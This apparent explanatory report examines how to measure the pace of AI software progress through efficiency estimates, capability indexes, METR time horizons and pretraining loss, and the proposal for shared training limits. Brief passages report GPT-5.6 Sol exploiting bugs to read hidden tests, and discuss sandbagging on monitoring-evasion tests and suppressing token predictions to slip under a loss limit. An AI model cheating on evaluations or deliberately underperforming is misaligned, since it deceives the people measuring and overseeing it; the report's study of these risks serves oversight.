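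Reinforcement learning can lead to underestimates or overestimates of software progress. Studies of pretraining loss leave out its benefits, so they underestimate overall software progress. Benchmark scores include the benefits, but public estimates of training compute may omit some of the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which case gains from that compute are mistaken for software progress.

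Inference compute, the compute a model uses when it runs, also pushes up estimates of training efficiency. Early reasoning models gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. Part of that gain came from reasoning longer about each question, which uses extra compute that a measure of training compute does not count.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, focuses instead on the compute needed to run a model, which training-efficiency measures leave out. His main source used the prices of open models to estimate that, excluding hardware improvements, the compute needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions had fallen 3.2-fold a year. He combined this figure with three estimates based on training and arrived at 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5.

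Secrecy about training compute makes estimates of software progress less accurate. Outsiders tend to overestimate the compute used to train new models, which makes software progress look slower than it is, but they can also overlook the compute used to generate training data, which makes it look faster.

Differences between companies also complicate the estimates. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers could differ by up to 61-fold in the compute they needed for the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry had raised efficiency only 7.5-fold over the period studied. The 2024 fit assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that this assumption could distort the result in either direction, and Ho accepts that the true growth rate could be as little as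 a ninth of his estimate.

### What the range means for a monitor

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Loss on standard texts | About 3× | 1.5–64×, with updated data |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined benchmark score | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher (2025) | Benchmark capability | 20× | 2–200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | Not stated |
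| Patel and Han | Ten easy benchmarks, small models | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Mainly a science benchmark, by running cost | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Ho's best guess (2026) | Capability, counting all training | 10× | 2–50× |

The ranges don't all cover the same kinds of uncertainty. For instance, Patel and Han's narrow range covers only the noise in their own experiment, while Ho's covers everything he is unsure about.

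This uncertainty affects how a regulator would read Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling of overall progress. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency has grown twofold a year, software has supplied 30% of overall progress. Software would then have to speed up 4.3 times to double the total, assuming compute keeps growing at the same rate. If efficiency has grown 50-fold a year, software would have to speed up only 2.4 times.

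Limits on training compute are even more sensitive to the estimated rate of software progress. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the 60-fold rate, matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3 × 10^22 in two years, 400 times less than at the threefold rate. A government that assumed the low rate could set its limit far above the compute that dangerous training runs need.

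The risk of a software intelligence explosion also depends on how fast efficiency is growing. Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff to get a version of r, the measure of feedback in Forethought's model. In his model, an explosion requires r to be above 1 and AI to take over new research tasks quickly enough. His central value for r is 1.07, and both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all his other inputs would remove only 24%.

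### Retraining old and new recipes at matched compute

A developer could avoid many of these problems by repeating the AlexNet experiment on its own models. It would use an old recipe, including the code, data and training settings, to train models of several sizes. It would then train models with the current recipe, using the same amounts of compute, and give all the models the same tests. The results form two curves of performance against compute, and the horizontal distance between them is the efficiency gain.

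That distance can vary, so the developer should report it at each scale. Suppose the old recipe needs 10^21 operations to reach one score and 10^23 to reach a higher one, while the new recipe needs 3.3 × 10^20 and 10^22. The gain is threefold at the smaller scale and tenfold at the larger. An outsider who saw only the larger result might assume that the gain was also tenfold at the smaller scale.

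A developer knows exactly how much compute each of its runs used, and comparing its own recipes removes the differences between companies. It can also train the old code on the new data, and the new code on the old data, to see how much each contributed to the gain. It can include reinforcement learning and count the compute it used, and where it used distillation, it can add the compute used for the larger model. Outsiders can do this only with public recipes and small budgets, as Patel and Han did.

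The results would still depend on how the developer ran the test. If engineers tune the new recipe carefully and leave the old one as it was, progress looks faster than it is. If they repair the old recipe with modern tricks, progress looks slower, which might suit a company close to a threshold. An old recipe may also become unstable at sizes its designers never tried, and some of the value of newer methods is that they make such large runs possible. The results would also depend on which older recipe the developer chose for comparison. Retraining both the previous recipe and a fixed older one would show recent progress and keep a long-term baseline.

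Training a model with an old recipe at the size of the latest model would take as much compute as the latest model did, so the developer would probably run the test only at smaller sizes and extrapolate. The extrapolation would be much shorter than the five orders of magnitude in the academic work. The developer also has to plan for the test in advance, because it can rerun last year's recipe only if it kept the code, data and settings.

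## What do capability indexes and time horizons show about the pace?

Outsiders can't rerun a developer's old training recipes, so they judge the pace of progress mostly by testing finished models. A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty for this. A test that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and every 2023 model would have scored near zero on a test hard enough for today's models. Researchers have built scales that cover a wider range by combining many benchmarks into a capability index, or by grading tasks by how long they take people.

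### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses a statistical method from education, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. A logistic curve links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model's capability therefore has to rise by about 35 points to take its score from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but by only about 13 points on ARC-AGI.

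Turning the formula round gives a model's capability from its score:

C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

A model that takes only WeirdML and scores 60% is more capable than one that takes only ARC-AGI and scores 65%, even though the benchmarks are equally difficult. WeirdML scores rise more slowly with capability than ARC-AGI scores, so a model has to be well above WeirdML's difficulty to reach even 60%. The first model's capability is 145.4 + 0.41/0.08 = 150.5, and the second's is 145.4 + 0.62/0.21 = 148.3.

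Nobody knows the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes beforehand, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities. This is possible because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks. In mid-2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks. The data don't determine where the scale starts or how large a point is, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Only differences between scores are meaningful, and even these are open to dispute. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the statistical model's assumptions determine which steps count as equal, as they do for IQ. A bend in the index's trend could therefore come from the scale itself, and is stronger evidence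 of a real change in pace if a different kind of measure shows one too.

A single score also doesn't show which subjects a model is good at. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score and a record 170 in mathematics, but it scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone watching for automated AI research would probably care more about the software score.

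### The index's trend and its latest records

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The rise became faster when developers introduced reasoning models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, had set a record of 174. The previous high was GPT-6 Astra's 169, and the new score was above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

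Five points is about four months of progress at the earlier rate, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2 is just one data point. The ranges around the top scores also overlap. A new version of the statistical method lets Epoch AI calculate how likely one model is to be more capable than another. GPT-6 Astra is 99% likely to be more capable than Fable 5.1, but only 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

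Scores can also change after publication, because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. A regulator who reacted to a record in the week of a release would therefore be relying on a provisional score. GPT-6 Astra's first score was 166, and its score in November was three points higher, a difference equal to more than two months of progress at the trend rate. The new statistical method moved the scores of strong models by only about one point on average, so most of the difference probably came from new test results.

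### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 to give capability a more concrete meaning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the evaluators measure it. They first pay skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Each AI model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate:

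probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. Suppose h is 10 hours and β is 0.6. The model succeeds on 35% of 20-hour tasks and 80% of two-hour tasks, so its horizon at 80% reliability is a fifth of its horizon at 50%.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model also does not have an even chance on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people who set the times were new to each task, so a two-hour task is two hours of work for a new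 hire and may take an experienced employee less.

In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the measurement for 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found nearly the same long-run trend. But *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, pointed out that recent models were improving much faster.

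| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3× |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months | 3.6× |
| January 2026 | 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8× |
| January 2026 | 2025 only | 3 months | 16× |
| November 2026 | Public models, on new tasks | 3.6 months | 10× |

Measured by the time horizons of public models, the latest pace of progress is 1.9 times that of 2019 to early 2025, but only 1.1 times that of 2024 and 2025. Progress by this measure sped up around 2024 and has changed little since. METR's assessment of Anthropic, which included internal models, found a more recent acceleration.

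The commentary predicted that horizons would return to the seven-month trend in 2026 or 2027, because developers would not be able to keep multiplying the compute they used for reinforcement learning. The November figure shows no such slowdown so far.

### METR's update of November 2026

METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for models. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. In May, METR began warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

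Kinniment and colleagues published results on a harder set of tasks on November 20. The best public models now complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, if the answers can be checked. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the people METR tested. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The increase from one hour to 27 in 20 months is reasonably consistent with that rate, at one doubling every 4.2 months, although the two horizons come from different tasks.

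The update also includes METR's own capability index, the MCI. An index built like Epoch AI's doesn't need human completion times, which is a growing advantage as tasks get too long for people to attempt in large numbers.

### Tasks that need judgement

Progress is harder to see on tasks where no program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

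Models are also getting better at these tasks. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

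The same weakness may explain why the models with the best scores still fall short in ordinary work. Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap by comparing the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their companies with horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, because it relies on a relationship between the ECI and time horizons that researchers estimated from much weaker models, and because METR's human times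 come from people without an employee's knowledge of the project.

A constant 33-fold gap would not affect estimates of the pace. It equals about five doublings, so real work would trail the benchmark by a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation predicted. If that continues, the standard charts overstate how fast AI is becoming useful for research.

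The evidence on acceleration has the same limitation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, but WeirdML had too few early results to rule one out. Tests with checkable answers might also miss an acceleration elsewhere, for example if models suddenly became much better at choosing research directions.

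### Why neither measure isolates software progress

Both the ECI and the time horizon measure what a finished model can do, regardless of the resources the developer used to build it. In their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year on the index's original scale. Their estimates can be used to divide that rise roughly between compute and software. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it adds 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 units, and better software adds 0.30. The total, 0.57, is close to the observed rise, and software accounts for about half of it.

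If the ECI started to rise 50% faster, software might be improving about twice as fast as before, or training compute might be growing about 25-fold a year instead of fivefold. The index would look the same in both cases, and only data on compute could distinguish them. Time horizons have the same problem because they closely track the index. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. By that conversion, a rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

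Developers can also raise scores by using more compute on each answer. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach the top of another index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The model produced almost four times as much text as the median competitor. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this kind of increase in compute drove most of the recent gains, but Ryan Greenblatt disputes this. Evaluators could reduce the problem by also reporting how each new model performs with spending per task capped at its predecessor's level.

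### Saturation and uncertainty at the top

As models approach a perfect score, small differences in score have large effects on the estimated capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 50% to 51% corresponds to a gain of 0.2 ECI points, while going from 97% to 98% corresponds to 2. If that benchmark were the only evidence, one wrongly marked answer in a hundred could look like seven weeks of progress. Epoch AI limits this problem by including a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, but this requires a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

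New benchmarks also introduce error. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the hardest ones, because few models have done well on them yet. The score of the first model that does well therefore depends partly on an uncertain estimate of difficulty.

Time horizons become imprecise in the same way. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The choice of statistical method also matters more as fewer tasks are hard enough to test the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected those of earlier models less.

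An error of this kind changes the apparent pace. Suppose time horizons seem to double three times in a year, but the last estimate turns out to be 20% too high while the first is right. Correcting the last estimate removes about a quarter of a doubling, so the doubling time rises from 4 months to about 4.4.

Errors that affect all models equally are less serious for monitoring the pace, because multiplying every horizon by the same number leaves the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were more sensitive. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor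 of 2.3 in either direction. If METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, the doubling time could be distorted too, but the reanalysis could not test this.

So the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, which helps in measuring pace but not in applying a rule that takes effect once a model's horizon reaches, say, 40 hours. Better measurements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost over a million dollars. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, tasks of that length would be too short to test the limits of new models within months.

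### Tuning and cheating

Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests, and Epoch AI acknowledges that this may inflate some ECI scores. Companies may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards.

METR's original tasks were especially vulnerable. *How to game the METR plot*, another LessWrong post, points out that only 14 of them took people between one and four hours, the range that mattered most in 2025. Their topics were public, so a company could raise its models' measured time horizon by training on similar problems, even inadvertently. A commenter replied that the exponential trend also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. That reply defends the long-run trend well, but it defends any recent acceleration less well, because the evidence for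 acceleration depends on the newest models.

Models sometimes cheat during the test itself. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploiting bugs to see the contents of a hidden set of tests, and extracting source code that described the expected answer. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup, and its time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated the cheating attempts. If a new generation of models cheats more and evaluators miss it, progress will seem to accelerate.

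### The delay before outsiders see a model

Public measurements also lag behind the models developers have. METR publishes a time horizon only after the model is public, and the evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks. METR (2026) had concluded by September 23 that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but this became public only on November 9, 47 days later. At the current doubling time, horizons grow by about a third in that time. Anthropic must also have had the model for some time before METR tested it.

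A constant delay between developing and releasing models postpones a warning without changing the measured pace, but companies can vary the delay. If a developer starts to keep its best models for internal use, progress will appear to slow even if its research speeds up. If it then releases several of them at once, outsiders will see a sudden jump, although the progress took place months earlier.

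## Can pretraining loss serve as a shared measure?

Unlike a capability index or a time horizon, pretraining loss can be measured while a model is still training and doesn't require a steady supply of harder tests. Companies rarely publish their loss figures, but OpenAI released its own on November 22, 2026, and proposed that developers base shared limits on such figures. Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on December 4.

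### What the number means

A base model reads a text one token at a time and, before each token, gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these guesses into a loss. For each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, then average over the text. For n tokens:

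L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose the text has two tokens, and the model gave the first a probability of 50% and the second 25%. Their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, so the average is 1.04. A model that gave both tokens a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^L, here 2.8, so the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is why OpenAI calls it log-perplexity.

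A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because a token to which it assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. The two tokens in the example take one bit and two bits. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or 1.43 bits per token, and a recent model reached 0.76, or 1.10 bits. If both models divide text into the same tokens, the newer one could store the same code in 23% less space.

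### Pachocki's proposal

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress on compression. A measure based on perplexity could therefore serve as a shared benchmark of general intelligence, whether people or AI did the research behind a model. As overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarises his figures, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models by then to be more aware of being tested, and today's main ways of checking their alignment to work less well.

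He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. They could then agree on a further limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

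Several OpenAI researchers soon stressed that this was not yet a specific proposal. Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed it and called perplexity a natural metric to build limits around. But a limit at 0.70 would rest on extrapolation, since nobody knows how to infer from a model's loss which abilities it has. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

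### OpenAI's curve and METR's fit

The chart covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of their training data. A model that had memorised the sample would predict it well without being any more capable. OpenAI has long favoured this test. In *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a conversation with that model's developers, one developer calls the internal codebase "still the best thing" to test on, because they know it isn't public.

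Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. They left out the last point on the chart, an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The factor of seven is uncertain. METR now gives a range of 4 to 10, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The factor also depends on an unusual baseline, a plateau that makes almost any later improvement look steep. Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but, as Mowshowitz points out, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

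A sevenfold faster fall in loss also does not mean sevenfold faster software progress. Loss depends on effective compute, so larger training runs lower it too, and the relationship is not linear. Suppose that no model could get below 0.50 on this code, and that each tenfold rise in effective compute closed a fifth of the remaining gap. A model at 0.90 would improve to 0.82, then 0.76, then 0.70, in smaller and smaller steps. Steady progress would look like a slowdown on a chart of loss, which makes OpenAI's steepening curve more striking.

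On these assumptions, going from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about 85 times as much effective compute. If the floor were 0.30, it would take only about 15 times as much. OpenAI could replace these guesses with measurements from its own small training runs and work out how much effective compute had grown. Dividing that by the growth in actual training compute would give an estimate of software progress in pretraining. Outsiders can't do this from the published curve, and Raschka wished for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis.

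### What could explain the break

For a monitor, the most worrying explanation is that AI is helping OpenAI improve its pretraining methods. The timing fits, but the curve doesn't show whether AI contributed to the research.

Larger training runs could produce the same curve. GPT-4.5, a larger model than those around it, reached 0.876 in early 2025 and stood out from the plateau. If OpenAI went back to training larger base models in 2026, some of the fall came from more compute rather than better software.

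The improvement might also come from a backlog of pretraining research. Raschka recalls that reinforcement learning for reasoning and the tools around models got most of the attention in 2025 and 2026. Better pretraining methods may have accumulated, and the first base models to use them would have gained several years of improvements at once. If so, the pace should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz notes that the improvement began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2 to the internal model, so it was not a single jump, but a large backlog could take several models to use up.

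The chart could also mislead if it doesn't correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz relays this concern about OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, there are fewer of them and each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text just as well. For example, if the same code takes 90 tokens instead of 100, a loss of 0.81 becomes 0.90. The switch happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a fall in 2026, but it could have hidden some earlier progress, which would make the old trend look too flat and the acceleration too large.

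OpenAI also concedes that its sample of code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and notes that recent models train with more focus on code. A test on code would then exaggerate their general improvement. Mowshowitz doubts that the break is an artefact. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) offers Mowshowitz some indirect support. It found that the losses of openly available models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated. OpenAI's models may differ, but the company could check by testing all 13 again on a larger and more varied sample.

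### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three internal models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2. According to Techkoll, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less distinct than OpenAI's. METR suggests that this is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat in earlier years, while Anthropic's kept falling. This difference between the companies is a good reason not to treat a factor of seven as typical of the industry.

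Like Pachocki, Kaplan wants companies to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. He calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects to basing a limit on it. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises his objections: loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it through their choice of training set-up or test format, and a limit on it could push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

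Older models illustrate what loss misses.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A monitor who tracked only pretraining loss would have missed most of the progress of 2024 and 2025. Between GPT-4o and o3, loss fell by 0.002, about a month's progress even at OpenAI's slow rate before 2026. The capability index rose by 22 points, about 19 months' progress at its recent trend of 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

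Kaplan's worry about manipulation is more serious for a limit than for a research tool, because a limit gives developers a reason to want a worse result. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. A subtler version would be enough to evade a limit. Suppose a model gives one token in every 200 a probability of one in a million, when it could have predicted that token with near certainty. This adds 13.8 / 200 = 0.07 to its average loss, raising it from 0.69 to 0.76. That would hide more than five months of progress at the 2026 rate, and the model would predict every other token as well as before.

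Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, but agrees that sabotage on a known dataset would be easy. An auditor could make sabotage harder by keeping the text secret and checking how losses are distributed across tokens, since a few enormous losses would stand out. Briefly retraining the model on similar text might also restore predictions the developer had suppressed.

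Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning is dangerous because it rewards a model for completing a task by any means that works. If the program that scores the model's attempts doesn't detect cheating, training makes cheating more likely. Pretraining has its own risks, but it doesn't reward models in this way.

Kaplan wants companies to track three things together instead of relying on loss: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. Those three things are closer to the actual dangers than loss is, but harder to measure. For instance, a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test of its ability to evade monitoring.

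### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

Ivanov estimated how quickly models improve when their pretraining loss stays the same. He took 19 open-weight (publicly downloadable) reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026 and predicted their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the base model's loss and the release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of that pace would remain if nobody could lower the loss any further.

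A limit on loss might therefore cut the pace of progress by half at most, if the result also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain. Developers facing such a limit would probably move researchers and compute into reinforcement learning, so progress would slow by less than half. Still, a halving could give safety researchers useful time.

Zach Stein-Perlman raised a different problem in a reply to Davidmanheim. Limits on the models a company trains don't stop its research. The company could keep finding better algorithms while at the limit, then make a large jump once the limit rose, and anyone who stole the algorithms could make the same jump without waiting. He prefers caps on compute or delays before deployment. Because research could continue under a limit on loss, a developer would still have to report its gains in compute efficiency, which it could measure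 in small training runs well within the limit.

### Why the capability indexes show no break in 2026

OpenAI's models show two changes of pace, one only in capability scores and the other only in pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, attributes that acceleration mainly to OpenAI and finds that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in 2024. It fell steeply in 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a matching acceleration.

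The mismatch is surprisingly large. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. At that ratio, METR's fitted fall in loss of about 0.12 between February and November 2026 would have added about 40 points to the index. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 a year later, only 20 points more.

Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note on December 5. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use a long output. Benchmarks usually let a model write many tokens before it answers, so a model that gets better at planning, checking and correcting itself can score higher with almost no change in loss. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly by using long outputs better during 2024 and 2025, and mainly through better pretraining in 2026.

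Suppose that the index rises by 14 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, better use of output might supply 12 of those points and better pretraining 2. In 2026, better use of output might supply only 5 and better pretraining 9. The index would rise at the same pace in both years even though pretraining progress had sped up more than fourfold. If the use of output then started improving quickly again, the index would accelerate, and loss would have given an early sign of that acceleration.

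METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Evaluators could test it by making old and new models answer benchmark questions without reasoning first. If the hypothesis is right, those scores should have begun to rise faster in early 2026.

### Making losses comparable across companies

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Comparing slopes also needs care, because a change of units makes a whole curve steeper or flatter. It is safer to compare how many times steeper each curve has become, since multiplying all of a company's losses by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged.

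A common limit would need a common unit. Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, according to Davidmanheim, so its models have a lower loss per token and would look closer to any fixed limit. Scoring per byte, the unit in which computers store text, removes this difference:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Loss per token can misrank models that split text differently. Suppose one company's model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80 nats, and another's splits it into 320 tokens with an average loss of 0.66 nats. The first model predicts the file better, even though its loss per token is higher, because its total loss is 200 nats (0.289 bits per byte), compared with 211 nats (0.305 bits per byte) for the second.

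The companies would also have to use the same text. It should be secret, so that no developer can train on it, and newer than the training data of every model in the comparison. Ivanov used only text from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The text should also include many kinds of writing, because his losses on individual datasets agreed less closely than his losses on mixtures of datasets. OpenAI's codebase would be a poor shared test, since OpenAI's models may have been trained on similar code and its rivals' models have not.

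A secret text can leak, and new models will eventually be trained on data more recent than the text. Whoever runs the test would have to replace the text regularly and score some models on both the old and new texts. Otherwise, lower loss on an easier text could be mistaken for sudden progress.

The test would also need rules about the model itself. A model predicts better when it can see more of the preceding text, so every company would have to give its model the same amount. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a base model. Developers can add worked solutions and examples of reasoning late in pretraining, and a company that measured loss before that stage would report a different number from one that measured it after.

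## How much of a speed-up is due to AI itself?

A steeper loss curve or a faster-rising capability index shows that progress has sped up, but not why. The cause matters because an acceleration from extra chips or a one-off discovery may fade, while automating AI research can produce better AI that speeds up the research further.

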